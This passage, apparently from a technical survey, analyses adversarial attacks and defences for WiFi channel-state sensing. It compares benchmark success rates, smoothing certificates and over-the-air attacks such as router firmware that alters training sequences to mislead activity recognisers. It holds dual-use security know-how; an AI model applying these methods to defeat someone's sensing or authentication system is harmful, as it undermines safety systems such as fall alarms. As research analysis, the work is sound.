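Adversarial training worked very well against FGSM and PGD, but DeepFool still fooled the FGSM-trained network on three-quarters of its recordings with the same budget. The study's explanation is that the networks had learned to resist only the attacks they trained on.

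A less favorable explanation is that training made harmful perturbations harder to find by following the gradient of the loss, but didn't remove most of them. A budget allows the same set of perturbations whichever algorithm searches it. If DeepFool found perturbations that work for 74.9% of the recordings, a perfect version of PGD would have succeeded at least as often, but the real one reached only 14.8%. PGD with more steps and random starts might have found many of the perturbations it missed.

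Of the three defended networks, the smoothed one had the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under its most damaging attack, although it never trained on adversarial examples. But the study doesn't describe how the attacks accounted for the vote. An attacker who knows about smoothing would average the gradient over many noisy copies, as the vote does. If the attacks used the underlying network's gradient on a single copy, the 70% is too optimistic. The order of the attacks gives some reason to suspect that they did. DeepFool was the most effective attack on the standard network but was less effective than PGD on the smoothed one, as one would expect if its perturbations stopped just past the underlying network's boundary and the added noise moved many copies back across it.

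Both defences were much more effective against universal perturbations from another room. At 17 dB, these patterns fooled standard networks in 89% and 95% of cases, but defended networks in a few per cent at most. Yin and colleagues argue that a network that resists this attacker should also resist weaker ones, such as an eavesdropper without labels. However, they computed all the patterns on substitute networks with standard training. When Czerkawski and colleagues gave the radar attacker an adversarially trained substitute, the attacker's examples were far more effective against the defended networks. Nobody has reported that test on SignFi.

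### What smoothing can guarantee

Smoothing also provides something that no test against particular attacks can: a proof that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label. In the form the study uses, the guaranteed radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share to a number of standard deviations. Yin and colleagues divide r by the length of the recording and square the result to get a guaranteed PSR.

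The best network, with noise 3 dB below the signal, classified 70.1% of the test recordings correctly with a guarantee at 43 dB. Less noise gave a smaller guaranteed radius, and the share fell to 27% with noise 7 dB below the signal. Too much noise made the votes less decisive, and the share was 26% when the noise was stronger than the signal.

A network that tolerates random noise at 3 dB has a guarantee only at 43 dB because the noise spreads over all 18,000 inputs. On average, only 1/18,000 of the noise power lies along any single direction, while an attacker can put all the allowed power into one. The noise has half the signal's power, and dividing that by 18,000 gives a PSR of about −46 dB. To reach the 43 dB guarantee, at least 91% of the noisy copies must get the same label, or 97% if the input also contains the phase and has 36,000 numbers.

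The proof doesn't cover the attacks in the study, which used ten times as much power as the 43 dB guarantee allows. It also takes a lot of computation, because each recording needs 100,000 noisy copies. A gesture recogniser could compute guarantees for test recordings in advance, but computing one for every gesture in real time would be difficult.

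## A WiFi benchmark at 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB

Yin and colleagues ran most of their attacks on one network design and on gestures. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) compares several designs on activity recognition and on identifying people. The first version of this benchmark, released in November 2025, tested six networks on three small data sets with budgets of 40, 20 and 10 dB. A later revision tests five networks on two collections, adds a 5 dB budget and reverses a conclusion about which networks are most robust. Both versions use only digital attacks.

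### The recordings

The revision uses NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench, two datasets recorded under very different conditions. NTU-Fi comes from a laboratory. *CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides 461 hours of CSI from 35 people in 26 places, collected mostly with ordinary devices such as smart plugs and speakers. People placed the devices where they liked, and neighbours, appliances and other WiFi traffic disturbed the signal.

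| Data | Task | Classes | People | Recordings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-Fi | Activities | 6 | 20 | 1,200 |
| NTU-Fi | Identities | 14 | 14 | 840 |
| CSI-Bench | Activities | 5 | 6 | 41,500 |
| CSI-Bench | Identities | 6 | 6 | 20,300 |

The benchmark used only part of CSI-Bench. Each CSI-Bench sample lasts five seconds and doesn't overlap with the next, unlike the sliding windows in several of the radar studies. The devices report different numbers of subcarriers, so Zhu and colleagues shortened the longer inputs and padded the shorter ones with zeros.

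Recognising activities is much harder on CSI-Bench. A Transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained only for this task labelled 75.4% of test samples correctly. Joint training on three tasks raised that to 88.1%, but the jointly trained model's accuracy fell to about 55% with new people or in new places, and to 62% with new devices.

### White-box success at four budgets

The table gives the revision's average success rates for white-box attacks on activity recognition. The attack was Auto-PGD.

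| Budget | Perturbation length, relative to the recording | NTU-Fi | CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| 5 dB | 56% | 64.8% | 69.4% |

These figures understate what an attacker with full control of the input could do. Each one averages over the five networks and two kinds of attack, an ordinary attack and one with constraints meant to imitate a real radio channel. Averaging over the budgets instead gives success rates on NTU-Fi recordings of 53.5% for the ordinary attack and 27.1% for the constrained attack. On CSI-Bench, the rates are 75.4% and 19.3%.

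The two sets of averages are consistent. For NTU-Fi, the mean of the four budget figures is 40.3%, as is the mean of 53.5% and 27.1%. For CSI-Bench, both calculations give about 47.4%. The budget figures therefore almost certainly weight the two kinds of attack equally, which makes it possible to partly separate the two kinds.

At 5 dB on CSI-Bench, the two success rates must add up to 138.8%. The ordinary attack can't exceed 100%, so the constrained attack succeeded on at least 38.8% of recordings. The same reasoning gives at least 18.4% at 10 dB. The constrained attack's four rates add up to only 77.2%, and these two minimums use up 57.2 points of that. Whatever their distribution, the remaining 20 points leave a fairly narrow range at each budget:

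| Budget | Published average, CSI-Bench | Ordinary attack | Constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 13.2% | 6–26% | 0–20% |
| 20 dB | 47.7% | 75–95% | 0–20% |
| 10 dB | 59.2% | 80–100% | 18–38% |
| 5 dB | 69.4% | 80–100% | 39–59% |

With a 20 dB budget, then, an unconstrained attacker fooled the average CSI-Bench network on at least three-quarters of the recordings, although the published average is below half. The ordinary attack starts to succeed more than 50% of the time at a budget between 40 and 20 dB, where the benchmark has no measurements.

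The ranges for NTU-Fi are wider. Assuming the constraints never helped the attacker, the ordinary attack succeeded on between 35% and 69% of recordings at 20 dB. This is consistent with the SecureSense experiments, where FGSM changed the labels of about 63% of the NTU-Fi recordings that the undefended network had labelled correctly, at a step that corresponds to 20 dB on unit-variance inputs.

Mixing the attacks also explains the large standard deviations in the benchmark. On CSI-Bench, the gap between 75.4% and 19.3% would by itself produce a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, even if every network and every budget gave the same result. The standard deviations in the first version are even larger. For NTU-Fi activities at 10 dB, the average was 61.1% and the standard deviation was 45.6 points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 49 points, which would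 require every result to be either 0% or 100%. Most of the tests must therefore have failed or succeeded almost completely. The standard deviation reflects this split and is not a margin of error for the average.

### What the constraints do to a perturbation

A person moving through a room changes neighbouring subcarriers in similar ways, changes the channel gradually, and affects nearby antennas together. An ordinary attack follows none of these patterns. It may raise one subcarrier and lower the next, then reverse both in the following packet. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes argue that such changes would be easy to detect or impossible to transmit, so their software reshapes the perturbation after each step of the constrained attack.

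It begins with frequency. The first version gives two formulas for how strongly subcarriers at frequencies f_i and f_j should be related, and one of them is

$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\left(2\pi\tau\,|f_i - f_j|\right)^2\right)$$

where τ is the delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the copies of a signal arrive. The software multiplies the perturbation by this matrix, so the new value on each subcarrier is a weighted sum of the old values around it. Take a delay spread of 50 nanoseconds, an invented but plausible figure for a room, and the usual subcarrier spacing of 312.5 kHz. The weight is 0.99 for the next subcarrier, 0.38 for one ten places away and 0.02 for one twenty places away. A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one subcarrier to the next cancels almost entirely, while one that rises and falls slowly across the band survives.

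Next, the software smooths the perturbation over time by taking a bell-shaped weighted average of each value and its neighbours. This removes changes faster than a moving body would cause.

The antenna step uses the correlation between antennas in clean recordings. Suppose two antennas have a correlation of 0.8, and an attack would raise the first antenna's value by 1 and lower the second's by 1. The procedure replaces the second change with 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, so the second value rises slightly instead of falling.

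Finally, the software rescales the result to use the whole budget, so the constrained perturbation has as much power as the ordinary one. It fails more often because of how its values are arranged, as expected from the idea behind NoiFi.

### How strict the constraints are

These constraints had very different effects in the two versions. In the first, constrained PGD succeeded on an average of 0.2% of NTU-Fi activity recordings, and on at most 5% even at 10 dB. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes concluded that physical constraints almost neutralise the attacks. In the revision, the average is 27.1%. Adding a 5 dB budget can't explain the increase, because by the calculation above, the revision's constrained attack succeeded on at least 17.8% of recordings at 10 dB.

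One likely reason is that the first version's constrained attack also penalized any difference in statistical distribution between attacked and clean recordings. The physics of radio propagation doesn't require this penalty, and an attacker who doesn't care about detection can ignore it.

The procedure may also smooth more than intended. A true projection doesn't change a perturbation that already meets the constraint, but averaging over time smooths it again at every step. Applying a bell-shaped average 100 times has the same effect as applying one ten times as wide once. In a 100-step attack, contributions from the early steps would therefore be far smoother than a single average at the chosen setting would make them.

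Results for universal perturbations give more direct evidence that constrained PGD was a weak attack. The first version used DeepFool steps to build a single pattern for each network at 10 dB, and tried two changes. One preserved the correlations described above, and the other averaged the updates over a batch of recordings to remove details specific to any one recording. UT-HAR, which another group published in 2017, covers seven activities, and its labels match those of the recordings that Ambalkar and colleagues attacked.

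| Correlations preserved | Updates averaged | UT-HAR | NTU-Fi activities | NTU-Fi identities | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 61.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 48.3% |
| No | Yes | 41.5% | 33.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Yes | No | 20.2% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 22.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

With correlations preserved, one fixed pattern fooled the networks on 32.5% of NTU-Fi activity recordings. PGD, which computed a new perturbation for each recording under similar constraints and the same budget, fooled them on at most 5%. A perfect attack on individual recordings would have done at least as well as the fixed pattern, so unless the statistical penalty ruled that pattern out, PGD missed many perturbations that would have worked.

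Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe the fall from 48.3% to 0.8% as the effect of adding realism. Preserving the correlations accounts only for the drop to 22.4%. The rest comes from averaging the updates when computing the pattern. The radio channel doesn't require this averaging, so an attacker could leave it out.

### A stand-in for transmission

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes assume that the constraints filter out perturbations that nobody could produce by radio. They didn't check this against transmitted attacks, and there are reasons to think the filter is too strict in some respects and too lenient in others.

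It is probably too strict about frequency. An attacker adds h^Eve h^δ to the measured channel. The room determines h^Eve, which varies smoothly across subcarriers, but the attacker chooses h^δ and can send a different value on each subcarrier. The statistics of natural channels describe the effects of a moving body, so they don't show what a transmitter can do.

The constraints also apply to the wrong quantity, because channels are smooth in the complex CSI, while the attack changes normalised amplitudes. If one subcarrier has a standard deviation of 1 and its neighbour has a standard deviation of 2, a channel change that adds 0.2 to both amplitudes appears as 0.2 on the first and 0.1 on the second after normalisation. Requiring the normalised values to be similar would penalise a perturbation that is smooth at the antenna.

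But unlike a transmitter, the constrained attacker still sees the complete recording before choosing a perturbation, knows exactly when each packet arrives, and doesn't have to work through an unknown path to the receiver. The 27.1% and 19.3% are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an over-the-air attack could achieve.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also suggest that physical constraints could serve as a natural defence. A digital attacker, such as malware that writes directly to the network's input, can ignore the physics of the room unless the system checks for these constraints, for example by rejecting recordings in which neighbouring subcarriers change in unrelated ways. Such a check would need testing against an attacker who knows about it. The constrained attack's success rates give a first indication of how often that attacker would still succeed.

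### Activities and identities

The revision used untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted attacks, which are harder, on person identification. Activity recognition appears more vulnerable in the results, but the difference could come from the type of attack rather than the task.

The first version ran both kinds of attack on both tasks, which gives an idea of how much the attacker's aim matters:

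| Attack, first version | NTU-Fi activities | NTU-Fi identities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted on both | 61.3% | 57.4% | 3.9 points |
| Targeted on both | 47.6% | 33.8% | 13.8 points |
| Untargeted on activities, targeted on identities | 61.3% | 33.8% | 27.5 points |

The gap in the last row's mismatched comparison is twice the gap for targeted attacks and seven times the gap for untargeted attacks. The networks and algorithms changed between the versions, so these figures can't be used to correct the revision's results, but they show that a large difference can come mostly from the attacker's aim. Identities were still somewhat harder to attack in both fair comparisons, although the standard deviations are around 40 points and the two tasks have different numbers of labels.

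The untargeted row combines PGD and DeepFool. The first version also lists DeepFool alone, at 58.8% for activities and 52.3% for identities. The combined figures are higher, so untargeted PGD must have done better than DeepFool on both tasks. The first version lists PGD at only 47.6% and 33.8%, but those figures are identical to the ones for targeted attacks.

Using ResNet-18, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured how easily an attacker could conceal each activity (make it look like any other) and promote it (make others look like it). The results varied widely between activities and between data sets. The operator of a fall alarm mainly needs to know how easily an attacker can conceal a fall, and an average over six activities doesn't show that.

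The identification task on CSI-Bench covers six people and six places, and Zhu and colleagues tested it on new devices but not in new places. That test may be missing because each person was recorded only at home, in which case a network could identify the person by recognising the room. The networks they trained identified people with 99.5% accuracy, far above the 75.4% that the same kind of network reached on activities. A room's walls and furniture leave a constant pattern across the subcarriers, and normalising each sample as a whole does not remove it. If a network relies on this pattern, an attacker would have to disguise the room, which may take a stronger perturbation than disguising a way of walking.

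### Small networks and simple networks

The first version concludes that small networks are less robust than large ones, while the revision concludes that simple networks are more robust than complex ones. These conclusions compare different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

The first version divided its six networks into "tiny" and "large" groups. The table gives the number of weights and the F1 score, which combines how many examples of a class the network finds with how often its predictions of that class are correct.

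| Network | Group | Weights | F1, NTU-Fi activities | F1, NTU-Fi identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | Tiny | 28,800 | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| State-space model | Tiny | 36,300 | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Gated recurrent network | Tiny | 82,000 | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Large | 227,100 | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| LeNet | Large | 619,800 | 97.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | Large | 11,170,000 | 95.1% | 100% |

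On undisturbed activity recordings, size made no consistent difference. Under attack, the tiny group did worse on all three data sets:

| Data | Attack success, tiny networks | Attack success, large networks |
|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | 42.9% | 35.9% |
| NTU-Fi activities | 41.7% | 26.9% |
| NTU-Fi identities | 30.4% | 25.6% |

The tiny and large networks differ in both size and training. The largest tiny network has about a third as many weights as the smallest large one, while sizes within the large group vary by a factor of 49. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained the large networks directly on labelled recordings. For the tiny ones, they first trained an autoencoder to compress each recording in time and reconstruct it, then replaced the reconstructing half with a small classifier. The compression, the training procedure or the size could each have made the tiny networks easier to fool.

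In the revision, the networks described as simple include a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has a simple structure but is very large because it connects every input number to every unit in its first layer. On NTU-Fi's 85,500 inputs, about 130 first-layer units are enough for 11 million weights. The revision's MLPs have between 11.2 and 96.0 million weights, depending on the data and task. The smallest is about as large as ResNet-18, and the largest has more than 3,000 times as many weights as the smallest network in the first version. Yang and colleagues, who also tested MLPs on WiFi data, note that their many weights make them slow to train and computationally demanding to run.

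Robust MLPs would therefore be at least as consistent with the first version's finding that larger networks resist attacks better as with a rule that simple networks do. The later version also changes the data, dropping UT-HAR and adding CSI-Bench, which covers many kinds of devices and places. Isolating the effect of size would require training one architecture at several widths, with the same data and procedure. Until someone does that, a developer who needs a network small enough for a router can't assume that a simple design will be robust.

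### Attacks computed on another network

The first version also tested transfer attacks, with the substitute and target models trained on the same data set. The table shows averages over the three data sets.

| Substitute → target | Aim | 10 dB | 20 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny → tiny | Untargeted | 83.2% | 57.1% | 4.1% |
| Tiny → tiny | Targeted | 67.9% | 38.7% | 2.1% |
| Large → large | Untargeted | 16.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
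| Large → large | Targeted | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Tiny → large | Untargeted | 9.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Tiny → large | Targeted | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Large → tiny | Untargeted | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Large → tiny | Targeted | 10.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Attacks worked well only from one tiny network to another. The tiny networks share an encoder, the part of the autoencoder that compresses the recording, and differ only in their classifiers and some later fine-tuning. An attacker whose substitute has nearly the same encoder as the target already knows most of the target, so the 83.2% is closer to a white-box result than to a test of an outsider's attack.

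The other rows better represent an attacker who has the training data but not the network. Such an attacker almost always failed at 20 dB. The untargeted figures may be somewhat too low, because the transfer tests included DeepFool, whose perturbations stop just past the substitute network's decision boundary and may not cross another network's. Attacks transferred about three times as often on UT-HAR as on the NTU-Fi sets.

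Yin and colleagues had far more success with transfer on SignFi at 17 dB, but they scaled their universal perturbations to the full budget, and their networks had to distinguish 276 signs.

When counting successes, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes must have left out the recordings that the networks mislabel even without an attack. Their formula counts every mislabelled input, and the large networks already mislabel several per cent of NTU-Fi activity recordings, so including these would have made success rates as low as 0.1% impossible.

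The universal perturbations were also less effective against large networks. Averaged over the four ways of computing the pattern, they succeeded on 11.0% of NTU-Fi activity recordings against the large networks and 42.7% against the tiny ones. The first version classes these as black-box attacks, but the DeepFool steps need a network's gradients, and that version doesn't mention a substitute network for computing them.

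### Adversarial training

The benchmark covers two main defences, adversarial training and randomised smoothing. For adversarial training, its first version used PGD examples at 20 dB and compared the standard form with TRADES. TRADES trains the network to label clean recordings correctly and penalises it when its predictions for the clean and attacked versions differ. SecureSense uses a similar penalty, but TRADES searches for the change to the recording that alters the predictions most.

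The next table gives the clean F1 score and PGD's success rate at the same 20 dB. The scores without a defence are averages over the three networks in each group.

| Data | Networks | Clean F1, no defence | Standard form: clean F1 | Standard form: attack success | TRADES: clean F1 | TRADES: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | Tiny | 93.8% | 75.4% | 26.1% | 85.9% | 32.8% |
| UT-HAR | Large | 96.3% | 97.8% | 12.2% | 96.4% | 14.3% |
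| NTU-Fi activities | Tiny | 95.8% | 95.0% | 17.7% | 95.1% | 16.4% |
| NTU-Fi activities | Large | 95.7% | 97.6% | 12.3% | 96.3% | 10.1% |
| NTU-Fi identities | Tiny | 94.8% | 91.8% | 22.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |
| NTU-Fi identities | Large | 99.8% | 98.4% | 7.6% | 97.9% | 9.3% |

For large networks, both forms of adversarial training kept attack success at or below 14.3% and lowered clean F1 by at most two points. On UT-HAR, standard adversarial training lowered the tiny networks' clean F1 by 18 points. They may have too few weights to learn both the activities and the attacks. Neither form was clearly better, since TRADES gave lower attack success on NTU-Fi activities and the standard form did on the other two data sets.

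The networks faced the same algorithm and budget in the test as in training. Yin and colleagues' gesture networks also resisted PGD after training on it, but DeepFool then fooled one of them on 45.6% of recordings. The low success rates are therefore an optimistic estimate of how well the defended networks would resist other attacks. The first version could have tested this with DeepFool, which it used against undefended networks.

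For identification, the revision reports a robust accuracy of 99.9%, which is higher than the clean accuracy of 95.8%. An attack can't make a network better at identifying people. Because the attacks on identities were targeted, the robust accuracy is probably the share of recordings that the network did not assign to the attacker's chosen person. A recording assigned to any other wrong person would then count as robust. The figure may show that impersonating a chosen person is difficult, but it doesn't show that the network still recognises anyone correctly.

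### What a certified radius of 0.59 covers

The revision's second defence is randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Yin and colleagues also tested. The reported certified radius is 0.59, meaning that no shorter perturbation can change the label. By the formula in Yin and colleagues' study, that radius requires 88% of the noisy copies to agree if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, or 99% if the standard deviation is 0.25.

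A radius means little without the length of the recording. An NTU-Fi input has 85,500 numbers, and if they have unit variance, its length is √85,500 ≈ 292. The guarantee in decibels is then

$$20\log_{10}\frac{292.4}{0.59} \approx 54 \text{ dB}$$

The following table compares the radius with the perturbations that the benchmark's budgets allow.

| Perturbation SNR | Length allowed | Multiple of the certified radius |
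|---|---|---|
| 54 dB | 0.59 | 1 |
| 40 dB | 2.9 | 5 |
| 20 dB | 29 | 50 |
| 10 dB | 92 | 157 |
| 5 dB | 164 | 279 |

The guarantee covers an attacker who shifts every number by up to 0.002 standard deviations, or a single number by up to 0.59. The weakest attack in the benchmark, at 40 dB, allows a perturbation with five times the L2 norm that the guarantee covers. The 10 dB attack has about 25,000 times the power. The proof does not cover these stronger attacks, though the smoothed network may well resist many of them.

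This calculation assumes that the software adds the noise to normalised data, but the revision's formula puts that in doubt because it clips values at zero. Clipping makes sense for raw amplitudes, which can't be negative, but it would erase about half of the numbers in a normalised recording. The proof still holds if the clipping comes after the noise, because the clipping then counts as the first layer of the network. However, the length of the recording changes, and so does the decibel figure.

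If the radius applies to amplitudes with a root mean square of 0.5, the guarantee is at 48 dB, and with a root mean square of 20 it is at 80 dB. The root mean square would have to be about 0.006 for a radius of 0.59 to cover a 10 dB attack on a recording of this size.

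## Attacks that must be transmitted over the air

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes reshaped stored perturbations to imitate a radio channel, and several other groups have transmitted theirs over a real channel. These groups often report much higher success than the benchmark's constrained attack achieved, but they used different budgets, gave the attacker different equipment and measured success differently.

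### What a transmitter can and can't control

An attacker who transmits has to act while the person is still moving. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 5 GHz channel stays roughly constant for only 20 milliseconds when someone moves at 1.5 metres per second. A two-second recording spans about 100 such intervals, and the attacker has to choose the perturbation for each one without knowing how the movement will continue.

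The effect of the unknown channel depends on where the attacker transmits from. A perturbation sent from a separate device reaches the receiver altered by its own path and by imperfect timing. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, a delay of Δt rotates the phase of a subcarrier at frequency f by 2πfΔt. A delay of 50 nanoseconds therefore rotates one edge of a 20 MHz WiFi channel by a full turn relative to the other edge, which ruins a pattern that depends on phase.

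An attacker who controls the WiFi transmitter avoids both problems by changing the training sequence from which the receiver estimates the CSI. If the transmitter sends x + b and the receiver expects x, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h(x+b)}{x} = h\left(1 + \frac{b}{x}\right)$$

The perturbation is part of the packet, so it can't arrive early or late. It travels through the same channel as the rest of it, so it multiplies the CSI by 1 + b/x.

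In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) checked this relationship with two software-defined radios. They scaled the training symbol of one subcarrier by factors from 0.5 to 3, and the average received amplitude was always within 9% of the intended value. They could also triple the amplitude of each subcarrier in turn.

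Receivers with several antennas are harder to attack this way. All the antennas receive the same training sequence, so the transmitter multiplies the CSI at each one by the same factor. If two antennas have equally strong channels and the ideal attack would raise the first by 20% and lower the second by 20%, the best compromise is to change nothing. If the ideal changes were +30% and +10%, the best compromise would be +20% on both. Kim and colleagues compared such compromises with attacks from a hypothetical transmitter that could address each antenna separately. The compromises needed less than 1.9 dB of additional perturbation to reach 50% success.

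The attacker also has to keep the data readable to avoid notice. If the attacker changes only the training sequence, the receiver decodes the rest of the packet with a wrong channel estimate. If the estimate is 1.5 times the true value, every data symbol appears to have two-thirds of its true amplitude. Slow modulations that store data only in the phase can survive this error, but faster ones also store data in the amplitude. A separate transmitter is also limited because WiFi devices wait to send when they detect too much other traffic.

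### Four attackers with different knowledge

In *IS WARS*, the attacker places a ZigBee device near the receiver and adjusts the device's power and position, without using a network's gradients. ZigBee is a low-power radio standard that shares the 2.4 GHz band with WiFi. Its packets last long enough to overlap whole WiFi packets, so the attacker doesn't have to align them. In the experiments, the attacker knew the WiFi channel and could observe the CSI but did not know the classifier. However, Kim and colleagues' comparison table lists the classifier as a requirement for this attack.

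Li and colleagues consider an attacker who installs malicious firmware on a router. In their main results, the attacker also has an exact copy of the trained network. The attacker computes one universal perturbation for each target label, and so does not have to predict the person's movement. Li and colleagues call this the first physical attack on WiFi sensing with deep learning, but *IS WARS* and the study by Liu and colleagues had already reported transmitted attacks.

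WiIntruder, the attack by Cao and colleagues, uses a separate transmitter with one antenna. They computed its perturbations on three published sensing systems and used them to attack four others. One target located people indoors, which none of the first three systems did. The attacker measures the channel to the receiver from routine WiFi messages and switches between variants of the perturbation every 0.2 seconds so that a defender can't filter out a single fixed pattern.

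GRAW, Kim and colleagues' system, runs on the router and bases each perturbation on the five latest CSI estimates, which cover about a tenth of a second. To train it, the team ran a gradient attack on complete recordings, then trained a second network to reproduce the result from past CSI alone. "Zero-knowledge" means that GRAW has no information about the target network, its sampling rate or which stretch of CSI it will classify. GRAW still needs labelled recordings of the activities, and the team envisages users switching it on and telling it when their activities take place.

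| Attack | Transmitter | Attacker's knowledge | Transmission tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IS WARS* | ZigBee device | WiFi channel and observed CSI | Two phones 1.5 m apart, 10 people, five activities |
| Li and colleagues | WiFi transmitter | Trained network and sample CSI | Software radios 2 m apart, 35 people, three places, six activities |
| Cao and colleagues | Separate radio | Three other sensing systems and the attacker's own channel | Software radios, eight attacker positions, two rooms |
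| Kim and colleagues | WiFi router | Labelled recordings of the same activities | Software radios with two antennas each, five activities |

To test GRAW, Kim and colleagues attacked seven recognisers using data from five environments, but they applied most of the perturbations to recorded CSI in software. They also transmitted perturbations in a live test, using the set-up in the table.

### How strong the signals were

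The four studies measure power in four ways, and only GRAW's results include a usable ratio. *IS WARS* gives the ZigBee device's transmit power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, which doesn't show how strong the interference was compared with the WiFi signal. At −15 dBm, the interference raised the average CSI amplitude by about 10%, which allows a rough estimate of the ratio. Interference exactly in phase with the WiFi signal would cause that increase at a PSR of −20 dB, while interference with a random phase would need about −4 dB.

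Raising this attacker's power above −9 dBm reduced the effect on the CSI, because the WiFi transmitter waited until the channel was quieter or the receiver discarded the damaged packets.

Li and colleagues limit the perturbation's norm to 0.05 of the signal's, which is −26 dB. They apply this limit when computing the perturbation, but a separate rule lets each transmitted symbol vary between half and three times its normal value. Halving a symbol changes it by half its normal value, or −6 dB relative to that value, and tripling it changes it by twice its normal value, or +6 dB. They don't report the ratio for the transmitted signals, so the perturbation in those signals may be considerably stronger than −26 dB.

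WiIntruder limits its perturbation to the largest variation in energy that the user's movement causes. The perturbation can therefore be as large as the effect it has to disguise, or about 0 dB relative to the movement. Its ratio to the whole WiFi signal would be lower, but Cao and colleagues don't report that ratio.

Kim and colleagues fix the average ratio of the perturbation's amplitude to the training sequence's (PSR). The table covers the live test and converts each PSR to decibels as 20 log₁₀ of the amplitude ratio. The attack result is the share of the recogniser's original accuracy that the perturbation removed.

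| PSR | Amplitude ratio | Power ratio | Attack result | Packets delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | 0.63 | 40% | Over 50% | 99.7% |
| −3 dB | 0.71 | 50% | Over 50% | 96.3% |
| −2 dB | 0.79 | 63% | Accuracy no better than guessing | Plotted only |

The paper doesn't state which formula it used. If it used 10 log₁₀, which engineers normally reserve for power, the amplitude ratios would be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.63. The budgets would then be −8, −6 and −4 dB on the scale used for the other studies.

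These perturbations are large under either formula. Because the change multiplies the CSI, the ratio at the router also holds for the receiver's channel estimate. A PSR of −4 dB is a perturbation SNR of 4 dB, which is a larger perturbation than any in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's benchmark. Under the other formula, the perturbation would fall between their 10 dB and 5 dB tests. Both figures describe unprocessed CSI, and the ratio could differ at the network's input.

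### How often the attacks worked

The results are easier to compare as a relative fall in accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy before the attack and A is the accuracy during it. Kim and colleagues call this the attack success ratio.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy during | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IS WARS*, ordinary ZigBee traffic | 93% | 76% | 18% |
| *IS WARS*, tuned attack | 93% | 53% | 43% |
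| Li and colleagues, activities | 96.6% | At most 9.5% | At least 90% |
| Li and colleagues, user authentication | 94.9% | At most 16.2% | At least 83% |
| Cao and colleagues, gestures | 88.8% | 9.2% | 90% |
| Cao and colleagues, user authentication | 90.8% | 22.5% | 75% |
| Kim and colleagues, −4 dB | Not given | Not given | Over 50% |

The "before" figures for Cao and colleagues are correct only if their published drops, 79.6% for gestures and 68.3% for authentication, are percentage points. Their introduction calls the gesture task "activity recognition", but the experiment covers 15 gestures. They also report drops of 65.2% for monitoring breathing and 78.4% for indoor localisation.

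*IS WARS* describes an accuracy of 53% as close to random guessing, although guessing among five equally common activities would score 20%. Ordinary ZigBee traffic alone lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, so the tuning accounts for a little over half of the 40-point drop.

The attack by Li and colleagues is the most demanding of the four because it is targeted. The receiver assigned the attacker's chosen label to 90.47% of activity recordings and 83.83% of authentication recordings, compared with about 1% or less without an attack. The activity average excludes recordings that already belonged to the target class, which would have inflated it. The choice of algorithm affected success rates over the air too. With five people in the apartment, the Carlini-Wagner method succeeded on 93.45% of transmitted recordings and FGSM on 64.08%.

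Those rates depend heavily on the attacker having the trained network. When the attacker used the right architecture but data from other people, targeted success fell to 66%. It was 49% against a convolutional network with a different number of layers, 27% against an LSTM and 20% against a Transformer. Random guessing among six activities would hit the target about 17% of the time. These transfer attacks were probably digital, although the paper doesn't specify whether the team transmitted them. It compares them with a white-box rate of 98%, which is closer to its digital results than to its transmitted ones.

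In the data set from GRAW's live test, most perturbed recordings were labelled "turn". If an attack turned every recording into "turn", and the five activities were equally common, accuracy would be exactly 20%, the same as for random guessing, so accuracy at that level doesn't mean that the network's answers are random. The success ratio also couldn't reach 100% in that case. If the recogniser started at 93% accuracy, the average for the team's own surrogate networks, a drop to 20% would count as a success ratio of 78%.

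The effect also varied between activities. At −3 dB, GRAW cut one recogniser's accuracy on falls almost to zero but reduced its accuracy on running much less.

### Effects on the data link

| Test | Packets delivered, no attack | Packets delivered, attack |
|---|---|---|
| *IS WARS*, ordinary ZigBee traffic | 87.63% | 49.11% |
| *IS WARS*, tuned attack | 87.63% | 84.10% |
| Li and colleagues | 85.76% | 83.77% |
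| Kim and colleagues, −4 dB | Not given | 99.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, −3 dB | Not given | 96.3% |

Ordinary ZigBee traffic made the WiFi link lose far more packets than the tuned attack did, but it reduced recognition accuracy less. Packets destroyed by interference never reach the classifier, so the attacker wants packets to arrive with distorted CSI. When both ZigBee devices transmitted, the link delivered 47.42% of packets and accuracy was 59%, slightly higher than under the attack alone.

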